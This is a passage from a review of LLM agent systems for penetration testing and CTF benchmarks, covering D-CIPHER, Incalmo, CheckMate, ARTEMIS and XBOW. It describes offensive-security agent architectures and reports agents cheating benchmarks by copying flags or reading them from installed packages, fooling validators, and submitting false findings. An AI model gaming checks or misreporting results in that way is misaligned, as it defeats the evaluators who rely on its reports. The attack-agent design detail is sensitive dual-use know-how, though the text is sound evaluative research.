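The models probably differed too. Udeshi and colleagues took EnIGMA's results from its paper, first posted in September 2024, but ran D-CIPHER on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The plain agent, rerun on that version, scored 13.0 per cent, almost level with EnIGMA. On HackTheBox, D-CIPHER solved 44 per cent of the challenges, the plain agent 38 per cent and EnIGMA 26 per cent. D-CIPHER solved nine more challenges than EnIGMA but only three more than the plain agent, so much of the apparent benefit of teamwork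 could have come from a newer model.

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, later ran both systems on the same three models. They used 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench and allowed three attempts at each, with a limit of about $3 per attempt. EnIGMA won every time:

| Model | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 10.6% |

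This comparison is fairer than the original one, but D-CIPHER's score with Claude is unexpectedly low. It scored 10.6 per cent in three attempts, whereas Udeshi and colleagues had reported 19.0 per cent from apparently one. Lee and colleagues had modified both agents to work with their test system, and they counted only flags that an agent submitted. They also found that 39 per cent of D-CIPHER's failed attempts ended because a program hung or waited for input, compared with 21 per cent of EnIGMA's. Some of the gap between D-CIPHER and EnIGMA may therefore reflect how well each scaffold handles interactive programs rather than the number of agents.

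D-CIPHER has done better than simpler single agents. In the study that also retested T-Agent, Fan and colleagues ran D-CIPHER and the plain agent on four open-weight models, with four attempts per challenge. D-CIPHER beat the plain agent on all four models, by 3.1 to 8.4 percentage points, and beat the study's own minimal agent by 1.3 to 7.2. But the budgets were unequal. The plain agent had 30 steps, while D-CIPHER kept its default settings, which in the original design allow the planner 30 rounds and each executor 100.

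D-CIPHER beats plain agents when it can take more steps, but loses to a better-equipped single agent when spending limits are equal. These results make He and colleagues' attribution hard to defend. The 5-point ablation result is a better estimate of what the planner added, though it comes from only one model and one set of runs. A useful next test would be to give D-CIPHER's executors EnIGMA's tools and run every challenge several times, with and without the planner.

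### What a captured flag measures

CTF challenges require real security skills, but NYU CTF Bench covers those skills unevenly. Just over half of its challenges are cryptography or reverse engineering, and only nineteen concern web security. D-CIPHER on Claude solved one of the nineteen, so its results provide little evidence about the kind of attacks HPTSA attempted. Findings also differ on which skills models have. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), which reviews several benchmarks, lists forensics among the models' stronger categories, but it was the weakest in Lee and colleagues' tests, at under 5 per cent.

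A CTF player also knows what to look for, because the flag usually has a recognisable format. The organisers may provide the target's source code, and the files for one Cybench task include a working username and password. By contrast, an intruder in a company's network has to decide which machines matter and what information is worth taking.

The player also knows that a solution exists, so it makes sense to keep trying. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every Cybench task and test it automatically. Shao and colleagues checked the NYU CTF Bench challenges by hand, though Lee and colleagues found five that lacked essential files. A real system may have no way in, so a large part of a planner's job there is deciding when to stop.

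D-CIPHER's planner also finds out immediately if it submits a wrong flag, and it carries on. A real attacker may not be able to tell whether a stolen password is current or a database is a decoy. Since each challenge runs in a sealed environment, no defender notices failed attempts and no bystander loses data when an exploit crashes a server. Udeshi and colleagues report that D-CIPHER covers 65 per cent more of the techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, than earlier systems, but using a technique on a puzzle is much easier than using it unnoticed on a defended network.

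A company that has left a default password in place, however, may be easier to break into than a hard puzzle. CTF challenges also tend to test one skill at a time, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so a planner has less to coordinate than it would in an attack across many machines. D-CIPHER's successful runs were generally shorter than its failures, so the results may not show how much the planner would help in long attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that carefully chosen CTFs can be effective proxies for real hacking. That seems right for finding and exploiting a flaw in a given program, but much less so for a whole intrusion.

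Published solutions are another problem with old challenges. Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, and its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6 to 24.1 per cent. Their logs contained 71 cases of cheating: 63 in which the agent copied a flag and eight in which it followed a published solution. In one case, it installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it. Udeshi and colleagues' original system had no search tool, but its container had internet access, and they don't report checking for copied answers.

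In a separate experiment without the search tool, Lee and colleagues told D-CIPHER not to use prior knowledge of the challenge, and its successes fell by 29 per cent, from 49 to 35 out of 360. They see the fall as a sign of contamination, though telling an agent to rely only on its own reasoning might also discourage it from using legitimate knowledge. The account by He and colleagues, quoted earlier, merges this experiment with the one that used the search tool and describes the 71 cases as memorisation.

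New challenges avoid most of this problem. Lee and colleagues entered both systems in five live competitions in 2025, where the average success rate was 6.3 per cent, compared with 14.4 on NYU CTF Bench. The live events were somewhat harder by the usual difficulty rating, so leakage can't explain the whole gap with any certainty. EnIGMA was ahead here as well, with 7.2 per cent to D-CIPHER's 5.3. (Other agents have since done far better against people, and He and colleagues mention one that placed first among 22 teams.)

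### The two benchmarks in 2026

D-CIPHER's scores are now mainly of historical interest. In May 2026, Fan and colleagues still listed its 22.0 per cent as the best published result on NYU CTF Bench, but their experiments easily surpassed it. Their minimal single agent, running on the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5, solved an average of 30.4 per cent of the challenges on the first attempt. With the same model and four attempts, D-CIPHER reached 42.2 per cent and the minimal agent 38.6. The agent that rewrites its own scaffold scored highest, at 54.7 per cent, with up to sixteen attempts. The experiments covered only open-weight models, so the scores probably understate what the strongest models could do.

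Results on Cybench have changed even more. In 2024, agents working without hints solved only tasks that the fastest human team had finished in eleven minutes or less, while the hardest task had taken people almost 25 hours. D-CIPHER solved nine of the 40 tasks. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges Anthropic uses in each of ten trials, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had also scored 100 per cent, over thirty trials per challenge.

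Other testers report slightly lower scores under different conditions. *CT0* (2026) reports 28 out of 33 for a model called alias3 and 27 for GPT-5.5, each with three attempts and a limit of $40 per challenge. Because scores this high no longer separate the strongest models, *CT0* switches to 171 guided subtasks, with one attempt and a small budget for each. The best comparison model scored 56.1 per cent on these subtasks.

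## Incalmo: a language-model planner with programmed specialists on multi-host networks

An intrusion into a company's network gives a planner much more to coordinate than a CTF challenge does. Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker on a single machine only has to gain wider privileges. In a network, the valuable data usually sits on machines that an outsider can't reach, so the attacker has to use each captured machine to reach the next. The attacker must also keep track of which machines exist, which of them can reach each other, which captured machines still respond, and which passwords work where, since a password found early may only become useful several machines later.

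The 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, shows the pattern. The attackers infected two public web servers through a flaw in Apache Struts, a framework for building web applications. The flaw had been public for two months. On one of the servers they found passwords stored as plain text, used them to get into the company's database servers, and copied personal data out of 48 databases. Patching the web servers or protecting the password file would have blocked this route to the data.

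Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, built a copy of this network as part of MHBench, a benchmark of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, designed ten by hand, drawing on reported breaches and standard office layouts, and generated the other thirty with a program. An attack succeeds if it obtains at least one critical asset, meaning a sensitive data file or full control of a key machine.

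### How earlier systems failed

Singer and colleagues first ran existing systems, including PentestGPT, on ten of the networks. The only one to take any data was ExpertPromptShell, a single LLM agent with a command line and a prompt that the researchers had written with a security expert. Running on Claude Sonnet 4, it copied data from one database in the Equifax network, and on both Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro it took some of the data in a network where each machine holds a password to another. Caldera, an automated attack program with over 1,000 actions and no language model, also made almost no progress.

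To find out why, the researchers wrote a reference solution for each network and compared it with the logs. ExpertPromptShell completed between 1 and 30 per cent of the required tasks, depending on the model and the network. The researchers then examined its failures by hand on the two networks where it did best. Between 47 and 90 per cent of its tasks were irrelevant, such as guessing passwords or attacking services that had no flaw. A task counted as irrelevant if nothing like it appeared in the reference solution. This could penalise an unusual but valid route, although the researchers checked for those.

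A further 6 to 41 per cent of tasks were relevant but used the wrong commands. The paper's text gives this as a share of the relevant tasks, but a chart caption gives it as a share of all tasks. Such errors set the attacker back more in a network than on a single target, because when an exploit fails, the attacker also can't see any of the machines behind the one it tried to capture.

Even when an exploit worked, ExpertPromptShell often repeated it for every command instead of setting up a lasting connection. Reaching a third or fourth machine this way means passing each command through a chain of exploits, any of which can fail. ExpertPromptShell also tried ordinary remote logins, but firewalls blocked them on most of the networks.

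The fourth problem was an overfull context. In one run, ExpertPromptShell issued 108 commands and produced a record of 54,000 tokens, including a single output of more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think that such records make models lose track of the overall plan. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other three problems. The record filled only about a quarter of Sonnet 4's standard 200,000-token context window, and in the measurements by Deng and colleagues quoted earlier, accuracy held up until the window was 40 per cent full. PentestGPT never issued more than six commands before giving up, so something else must have stopped it.

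### High-level tasks and the programs that execute them

Incalmo's language-model planner chooses among five tasks instead of using the command line. The tasks are to scan a network, move to another machine, gain wider privileges, search a machine for information, and copy data out. The planner writes its choice as a short Python function, which can contain loops, so it can order a scan of every known network or an attack on 48 databases in a single decision.

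Programmed specialists then carry out the tasks and, unlike HPTSA's specialists, contain no language model. One runs standard scanners and interprets their output. Two others handle moving between machines and gaining privileges by matching known flaws to a library of exploits and running the right one. A fourth searches the directories that usually hold passwords and valuable data, and a fifth finds the shortest route for sending data back to the attacker.

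Three services support the planner and the specialists:

- The environment-state service keeps a database of the machines, software and passwords discovered so far. The planner queries it when it needs a fact, so old scan results don't have to stay in its context.
- The attack-graph service combines this record with what it knows about which machines can reach each other, and lists possible routes to a target. It finds them by brute-force search.
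- The command-and-control service maintains connections to captured machines, so that no specialist has to repeat an exploit to run a command.

In a published run on the Equifax network, Sonnet 4 ordered a scan that found two vulnerable web servers. It had one infected, but this gave no further access, so it turned to the other, where the search specialist found the database passwords. Sonnet 4 then ordered attacks on all the databases, and the last specialist routed the data out through a web server. Sonnet 4 had to recognise that the first server was a dead end and choose the order of tasks, but it did not have to write exploits or work out a route for the data.

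### Thirty-seven networks out of forty

With Sonnet 4 as planner, Incalmo took at least one critical asset in 37 of the 40 networks, while ExpertPromptShell, using the same model, did so in three. Chance cannot explain a gap this large, though it could explain HPTSA's lead of six targets to three. ExpertPromptShell did not take more assets than Incalmo in any network. Both systems had five trials per network and 75 minutes per trial, but the paper doesn't compare their token use.

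Success here means taking at least one asset in at least one of five trials, a low standard that Incalmo usually exceeded. It took at least one asset in all five trials on 28 networks and in one to four trials on nine others, so its success rate per trial must lie between about 75 and 88 per cent. Even with all five trials combined, it took every critical asset in only nine networks and at least half in 21. ExpertPromptShell never took more than 24 per cent of a network's critical assets.

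Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes, although a chart of the time needed to take every asset goes up to 70 minutes. They cost at most $15 in model fees. The most expensive run, on the older Sonnet 3.5, used 5.75 million input tokens, whereas Sonnet 4 averaged about 269,000.

Most of the shortfall that Singer and colleagues describe came from the planner. In the three networks where Incalmo failed, it needed to scan both from outside and from a captured machine, but the models didn't seem to allow for the two scans giving different results. In other networks, the planner sometimes stopped after taking one asset, although the attack-graph service could have provided further routes.

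### Changing the model and removing components

The researchers repeated the test on ten networks with different planners and with parts of the system missing.

| Version | Planning models tried | Networks with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Full Incalmo | 10 | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Planner cannot query the state and attack-graph services | Several | 1 to 5 fewer than full Incalmo |
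| 19 low-level actions in place of the five tasks | 10 | 0 of 10 with every model |

Model size mattered surprisingly little. Small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini together succeeded on nine of the ten networks with Incalmo, while larger models using ExpertPromptShell together succeeded on two. Both totals are generous because they pool attempts by several models. In the Equifax network, Haiku 3.5 copied all the databases (the paper gives their number as 25 here and 48 elsewhere). In one trial, however, it wasted 35 minutes by infecting 15 web servers twice.

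The models never succeeded when the five tasks were replaced with low-level actions, such as reading a file or exploiting one particular flaw. These actions mirrored the library that the specialists use, so the models had much the same exploits available but still could not combine them into an attack. This is good evidence that the high-level tasks help. However, this version did even worse than ExpertPromptShell, which had no services to help it but could run any command, so restricting the models to 19 actions may have contributed to the failure.

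The services had a smaller effect, and its size is uncertain. The paper's main example compares GPT-4o mini, which succeeded on three networks without access to the services, with the larger GPT-4o, which succeeded on eight with access. The specialists also kept using the services throughout, so the experiment measures only what the planner gained by consulting them.

### When the specialists were language models too

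None of these tests involves a team of LLM agents, because Incalmo normally has only one language model. Singer and colleagues built such a team as an extension by writing a language-model version of each of the five specialists. These versions worked out their own low-level commands but could still use services such as command and control. Sonnet 3.5 served as both planner and specialists on three networks: the Equifax copy, one modelled on the Colonial Pipeline attack, and one in which every machine has an exploitable flaw and access to the data requires wider privileges.

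The system succeeded on none of the three networks when all the specialists were language models. The researchers also replaced one programmed specialist at a time with a language model, and whether the system could succeed on all three networks depended on which specialist they replaced. For example, it took critical assets in every network when a language model handled movement between machines. The researchers report similar results with Sonnet 4.

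One likely explanation is that errors multiply. Suppose an attack on the Equifax network takes five tasks: scan, move to a web server, search it, move to a database, and copy the data out. Suppose also that programs never fail and that a language-model specialist completes its task half the time. If only movement uses a language model, the attack has two unreliable steps and works one time in four. If every specialist is a language model, the chance is

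0.5^5 ≈ 0.03,

or about one in 32. These figures are invented, and a planner that orders a failed task again would improve the odds, but they show how specialists that look promising one at a time can make a hopeless team.

A single bad specialist may also have made the whole team fail. Singer and colleagues say that the language-model versions showed promise at movement, scanning, gaining privileges and copying data, but they don't mention searching a machine for information. If the search specialist rarely found the passwords, any attack that depended on them would fail however well the others worked. A run with four language-model specialists and a programmed search would distinguish between the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

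To limit costs, the test also allowed each specialist only ten interactions per task, whereas D-CIPHER's executors could have up to 100 rounds. Debugging a single command can easily use up ten. The result shows that this planner, with the same five tasks, couldn't make up for unreliable specialists. But the test covered only three networks and used mainly one 2024 model, which is too little to conclude that teams of LLM agents can't attack networks.

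Incalmo leaves the planning to a model and the execution to programs. A later experiment that left the execution to models supports the same conclusion. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) gave models a plan written by an expert and had them issue the commands on a small Windows network. On a nine-task attack, three of five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, completed every task. On a ten-task attack that passed through more machines, none of four models completed more than six tasks, even in the best of several runs, so a sound plan was not enough. Even successful runs often needed many attempts at a single step, and one such step took nine attempts, 11 minutes and 53,000 tokens.

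Mamun and colleagues object that Incalmo's programs hide the errors that most often stop an autonomous attacker, such as faulty syntax. This seems right as an objection to using MHBench scores to measure what a model can do unaided. It is a weaker objection to Incalmo as a system, which was designed to remove those errors.

### A team or an interface

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) lists Incalmo among multi-agent frameworks, and in a loose sense it is one. But the gain from three networks to 37 came from the programs, not from a team of LLM agents, since each system had one language model and the two differed in their tools. The version that did use a team of LLM agents failed on all three networks.

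Singer and colleagues can fairly reply that they never relied on the number of agents. They present their contribution as the choice of tasks, the division of work between model and code, and the interfaces that connect them. On this view, finding the right interface is an achievement in itself, much as a good programming language lets people write programs they could not have written in machine code. The ablations support them, since small models did well with the five tasks and every model failed when it had to combine low-level actions itself.

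It is unclear how well Incalmo's interface would generalize beyond the benchmark, because the actions it offers closely match the benchmark's attack steps. The program that generated 30 of the networks builds attack paths from two kinds of step, moving to another machine and gaining wider privileges, and assigns each step a known flaw or a misconfiguration such as an exposed password. Incalmo has a specialist for each kind of step. In a summary of an earlier version, Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that threatening real networks would require new ones.

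It is therefore unclear how much the language model contributes. A simple script could scan whatever is visible, attack whatever is vulnerable, search each captured machine and repeat. Such a script might succeed even though Caldera failed, since Caldera used its own actions instead of Incalmo's specialists. Running the script with Incalmo's specialists and services would be an easy way to test what the planner adds. Until someone does this, the evidence supports the combination of planner, tasks and programs, with the programs clearly indispensable. Whether the combination is needed also depends on the model, since according to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has completed the Equifax attack in two of five trials with only a command line.

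### From emulated networks to real ones

Every flaw in MHBench is already known, and the exploits come from human-written libraries. Incalmo can combine known weaknesses in a network it has not seen before, as many real intruders do, but it cannot find a new flaw. Someone must add a new exploit or specialist before Incalmo can attack unfamiliar software.

The networks are also easier than real ones. A checking program confirms that each has a route to every goal, the generated networks allow all traffic between connected sections, and nobody defends them. Peng and colleagues note that multi-host networks are expensive to build and maintain, and consider GOAD, another test network, the closest to a real corporate Windows environment. Singer said in an article carried by CIO Dive that it was unclear how well Incalmo would generalise to other networks.

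Lin and colleagues ran Incalmo with GPT-5 on a real university network of about 8,000 machines, where it stalled during early reconnaissance and found no vulnerabilities. They attribute this to its "rigid task graph". The network's size may also have contributed, since MHBench networks have at most 50 machines and Singer and colleagues describe their route search as adequate for hundreds. Lin and colleagues tested Incalmo with only one model and gave it only a list of targets because, unlike most of the other systems in their test, it couldn't take their written instructions. The result raises doubts about how well Incalmo generalises, but a test of one configuration can't show which part of the design caused the failure.

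### CheckMate: a classical planner with LLM executors

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes CheckMate, a system that nearly reverses Incalmo's division of work. Classical planning is an older branch of AI in which each action has explicit preconditions and effects. For example, an exploit for a certain program becomes available only after a scan has identified that program. CheckMate's planner uses the facts established so far to list every action that is currently possible. The reversal is incomplete because a language model still chooses which action to take next. An LLM agent then executes it from a prepared template, and rules or another language model turn the output into new facts.

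Wang and colleagues tested CheckMate on 120 targets from Vulhub, a collection of vulnerable applications. It obtained an interactive session on the target in 88 per cent of its attempts, and they report success rates more than 20 per cent higher than those of Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. On 20 targets that both systems could solve, CheckMate cost $0.68 and took 7.75 minutes on average, less than half of what Claude Code needed with the same model. When the researchers ran each task three times, CheckMate succeeded in all three runs on every task, while Claude Code did so on 75 per cent of tasks.

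The published example shows where the savings come from. CheckMate took three steps, in which it scanned all the target's ports, confirmed the version of the software it found, and ran the matching exploit. Claude Code took 26 steps, scanning the ports in several partial passes and abandoning attempts partway through, and it missed the most suitable exploit.

Like Incalmo, CheckMate depends on knowledge that people supply beforehand, here as prepared actions for specialised attack tools. One ablation gave Claude Code a searchable database of such tools, and another gave it a structured planning file. Both helped, but CheckMate remained cheaper and faster. Neither ablation gave Claude Code the prepared actions without the planner, so the contribution of classical planning itself remains uncertain. Vulhub targets are also single applications that offer few chances to move between machines.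 CheckMate's results therefore show that explicit planning can make an LLM agent cheaper and more consistent on one target, but they don't test whether it would help an agent decide where in a network to look next, which Incalmo's planner struggled to do.

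## ARTEMIS and XBOW: agent systems on live targets

A December 2025 study compared LLM agents with human professionals on the live university network where Incalmo stalled. Lin and colleagues recruited ten penetration testers and ran six existing agent setups alongside ARTEMIS, their own planner-led team of agents. One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. Earlier that year, agents from XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests, reached the top of a public ranking of bug hunters. In both cases the targets were working systems that nobody had deliberately made vulnerable, so nobody knew beforehand how many flaws they contained.

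### How ARTEMIS divides the work

ARTEMIS breaks the assignment into a long, nested to-do list before its planner starts. The planner, which Lin and colleagues call the supervisor, works through the list by starting executors, reading their logs, sending them follow-up instructions and shutting them down. It also keeps notes, searches the web and submits findings. The executors are modified copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. D-CIPHER's planner waits while an executor works, but the ARTEMIS supervisor keeps working, so several executors can run at once. In the study, up to eight ran at the same time, with an average of 2.8.

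As in PenForge, each executor gets a prompt written for its task. A separate module writes these prompts, so the drafts stay out of the supervisor's context. Each prompt suggests tools, describes how the executor should behave and limits it to the agreed targets.

Agents often decide they have finished long before their time is up. When the supervisor does this, the scaffold summarises the work so far, clears the context and starts a new session from the summary.

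Every finding must also pass a triage module, which rejects anything that is not a plausible vulnerability, lies outside the agreed targets or repeats an earlier finding. The module then tries to reproduce the remaining findings. If a finding fails either step, the module sends the reason to the supervisor. Otherwise, it rates the severity and writes the report.

### Ten professionals on a network of 8,000 machines

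The network's 8,000 machines belonged to the university's computer science department and were divided into twelve sections, five of them reachable only through a private connection. Each professional received $2,000 and worked for up to ten hours over four days. The agents used the same kind of virtual machine as the professionals. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten hours.

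Each valid finding earned a severity score, from 1 for an informational issue to 8 for a critical flaw, plus a technical complexity score. The complexity score was D + E if the tester exploited the flaw and D − 0.2E if the tester only confirmed it, where D is the difficulty of detecting the flaw and E the difficulty of exploiting it, each on a ten-point scale. A critical flaw with D = 2 and E = 8 was therefore worth 18 points if exploited and 8.4 if only confirmed. Lin and colleagues rewarded difficulty in order to measure skill, whereas ordinary penetration tests favour whatever is easiest to exploit.

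The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS. One used GPT-5 throughout. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 for the executors and rotated the supervisor among five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The table shows both versions, the other agents that found anything, and three of the ten people.

| Rank | Entrant | Submitted | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
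| 1 | Highest-scoring person | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-highest person | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring person | 3 | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| 14 | Cy-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| 15 | Cy-Agent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

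Mixed-model ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on the unusual scoring, since it would have come second on severity alone and third on complexity alone. The winner had also done a good deal of reconnaissance before timing began. The GPT-5 version's seventh place is less secure, because it beat the next person by 0.2 points.

ARTEMIS was much less reliable than the human testers. The study lists 71 findings submitted by the ten professionals, of which one was false and one a duplicate. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which six were false and one a duplicate, even though the triage module had approved them all. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that a default password worked because the server had returned a success code, but the server had sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at a screen would have noticed.

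In their abstract, Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 variant came seventh, while the one that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the professional rate, which the researchers based on average American salaries. At these rates, ten hours of the cheaper variant cost about $30 per valid finding and ten hours of the more expensive one about $66, compared with about $87 for the professionals. These figures exclude the cost of supervision. A member of the research team watched every agent run from start to finish, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network.

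### Where the agents did better and worse than people

ARTEMIS's main advantage was that it could follow several leads at once. When a scan found something interesting, the supervisor immediately sent an executor to investigate. The second-highest-scoring person noted a directory server that deserved a closer look but never went back to it. ARTEMIS found that the same kind of server gave out information without a login, and exploited it straight away.

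ARTEMIS works from a command line, which helped it in one case and hurt it in another. Both versions broke into an old server-management device whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its page, while the human professionals gave up when their browsers failed. But eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-desktop page that needs a mouse and a screen, and ARTEMIS did not. It looked up known problems with the remote-desktop product, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. The best professionals tended to use a finding to get further in, whereas ARTEMIS usually submitted it and looked for the next one.

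Lin and colleagues tested whether ARTEMIS could find flaws it had missed by giving the GPT-5 version hints about four that people had discovered. There were five levels of hint and a two-hour limit for each trial. ARTEMIS found each flaw at least once, which the researchers take to mean that recognising a flaw is harder for it than exploiting one. That fits the failures of HPTSA and the lone agents in earlier tests. However, ARTEMIS succeeded in only eight of the twenty trials, and only one of those successes came from the eight trials with the two weakest levels of hint. It found one flaw, an SQL injection, only with the strongest hint. The strongest hints may also have spared it some of the technical work.

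### The missing defender

The university's network had real defences, including host firewalls, strict patching and, on its more sensitive systems, intrusion detection. This makes the study more realistic than MHBench or a CTF. But the IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked, and detection did not affect the score.

The lack of an active defence matters particularly for a team of agents, because eight executors probing different machines make more noise than one person at a keyboard, and the supervisor prolongs that noise by starting a new session whenever it has nothing left to try. Staff who were trying to stop ARTEMIS might have cut off its access in the first hour because of the same parallel, sustained probing that was its greatest strength in the study. The human testers weren't trying to hide either, so the ranking under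 a real defence could go either way. Nobody has tested this on the study's network.

The test also lasted only ten hours, while most penetration tests last one to two weeks, so it left out the slow work of learning how an organisation operates. With ten people and one scored run of each agent, the sample was too small for Lin and colleagues to test whether any difference was statistically significant.

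### How much of the gap came from the team

Using GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2, Codex 38.6 and Cy-Agent 19.4. Because the model was the same, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the scaffolds. This is reasonable, though chance could also explain the difference because each was run only once. ARTEMIS also differs from the other two in its to-do list, notes, prompts, sessions and triage module, as well as in having executors. Lin and colleagues leave ablations to separate these effects to future work.

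The systems differed most in running time. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes and Cy-Agent in just under two hours. ARTEMIS's executors are modified copies of Codex, so comparing ARTEMIS with Codex comes closest to testing a team against one of its own members. Codex had four valid findings after 20 minutes, and ARTEMIS had six after ten hours. One control would be to restart Codex with a summary of its earlier work each time it stopped, until ten hours had passed. If Codex then matched ARTEMIS, ARTEMIS's advantage would come from working longer, which doesn't require a team.

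The other multi-agent systems did not do well either. Incalmo found nothing. Claude Code, which can also call sub-agents, and MAPTA, a team built for web penetration tests, refused the task outright, so their scores of zero are little evidence of their abilities. The same models did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS, and Lin and colleagues attribute this to its scaffold and prompts.

On Cybench, the CTF benchmark, ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent of challenges and Cy-Agent with GPT-5 solved 45.9 per cent, a difference of about one challenge. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. They had expected no gain because ARTEMIS adds planning, not knowledge. The result is equally consistent with the team helping only on large targets and with the scaffold helping only when a run can last ten hours.

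The researchers designed a second version of the scaffold after analysing how the second-highest-scoring person had worked on this same network. If the scored runs used that version, ARTEMIS benefited slightly from a competitor's work. The study gives suggestive evidence of multi-agent uplift, because a team did best among the agents on the kind of target where planning should matter, but it does not measure how much of the result was due to using a team.

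The performance gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS is also hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues attribute it to the strength of the models, but the better version also mixed models from different companies, and evidence from XBOW suggests that mixing models can improve results by itself.

### XBOW's solvers and validators

XBOW splits a penetration test into many small searches. *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025), written by one of the company's researchers, describes how part of the system maps the website and collects leads. It then calls an executor, or "solver", to look for one kind of flaw in one part of the site. A solver typically gets 80 actions. After that, XBOW finds it more efficient to start a new solver, without the mistaken assumptions the old one has accumulated, than to let the old one continue.

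XBOW considered having a stronger model plan and check on each solver's progress, but decided against it because of the overhead. Ziegler argues that a solver is searching, so the money is better spent on more independent searches than on supervising each one. Alternating between two models at random within a single solver did help, without either model being told about the other. On XBOW's test set, two runs of Claude Sonnet 4 solved 57.5 per cent of challenges between them, and one run each of Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 57.2 per cent. Two runs of a solver that mixed both models solved 68.8 per cent. The number of model calls stayed the same, so the gain came from variety and needed no extra agents. Mixing two models from the same developer brought no such gain.

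A system that tries this often needs a good way to discard failures. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk by another XBOW researcher, explains why with a medical example. Suppose a test for a disease is right 99 per cent of the time, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. The chance that someone with a positive result is ill is

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.01.

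Because exploitable flaws are rare, even a model that judges them quite accurately will mostly raise false alarms. XBOW therefore has the agent supply evidence and, for many kinds of flaw, uses ordinary code to check it. To confirm cross-site scripting, a program opens the page in a browser and checks whether the agent's script runs. When the owner cooperates, the testers can also hide a random string where no outsider should be able to read it, much as in a CTF.

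Agents sometimes cheated by passing the cross-site scripting check without finding a flaw. Dolan-Gavitt describes three ways they did this, each of which exploited an oversight in the checking program. Some flaws are also hard to check with a program, which can detect whether a script ran but not whether a customer should have been able to approve their own refund.

With validators in place, XBOW could make a very large number of attempts. In one project it took a large set of published web applications and attacked each one 100 times for each of several kinds of flaw. By the time of the talk, it had reported 174 vulnerabilities, almost half of them one form of cross-site scripting, and had about 650 more issues waiting. These flaws were new, unlike the ones HPTSA targeted. But a single agent with 100 attempts and the same validators might have found many of them, and XBOW has not published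 a comparison with such an agent.

### XBOW on HackerOne

HackerOne is a platform where organisations invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities, often for a payment called a bounty. After testing its system on 104 practice challenges of its own, including the thirty used in Bouchari and colleagues' study, XBOW entered it on HackerOne in 2025. The system ranked first in the United States by June. Waisman (2025), XBOW's head of security, writes in *XBOW on HackerOne* that it also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter, after which XBOW stopped pursuing the ranking.

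The figures in XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* are more modest than the headline. XBOW had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. Organisations had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted another 303 as valid, a total of 41 per cent. Another 158 reports were awaiting a decision. Of the rest, 208 were duplicates, 209 were "informative" (possibly true, but not something the organisation would act on) and 36 were not applicable. Organisations accepted about 49 per cent of the reports they had decided on. The share rises to 72 per cent if duplicates are included, since these are usually real flaws that somebody else reported first. Both figures are respectable for an automated system, but they don't support the post's claim that organisations confirmed every submission as a real security issue.

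HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), covering July 2024 to June 2025, says that 49 per cent of reports from "hackbots", its word for autonomous agents, were valid. Williams, in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, gives the total as just over 1,100 reports and adds that 78 per cent of the valid ones concerned cross-site scripting. XBOW probably submitted most of the hackbot reports, which suggests that most of the flaws it found were also cross-site scripting.

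Outside commentators agree that XBOW did best on simpler flaws. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins put its score at around 17 on a scale that runs to 50, which he took as a sign of low- to medium-severity work. The security specialist Amélie Koran called the findings "surface material". Casey Ellis, who founded a rival platform, said that such agents find flaws that are easy to test for and for a program to confirm, as one would expect of a system built around validators. Oege de Moor, XBOW's founder, disputed the description. XBOW's post lists 54 critical and 242 high-severity submissions over 90 days, but its severity figures cover 885 reports, about twice as many as organisations had accepted, so they must include many that were undecided or rejected.

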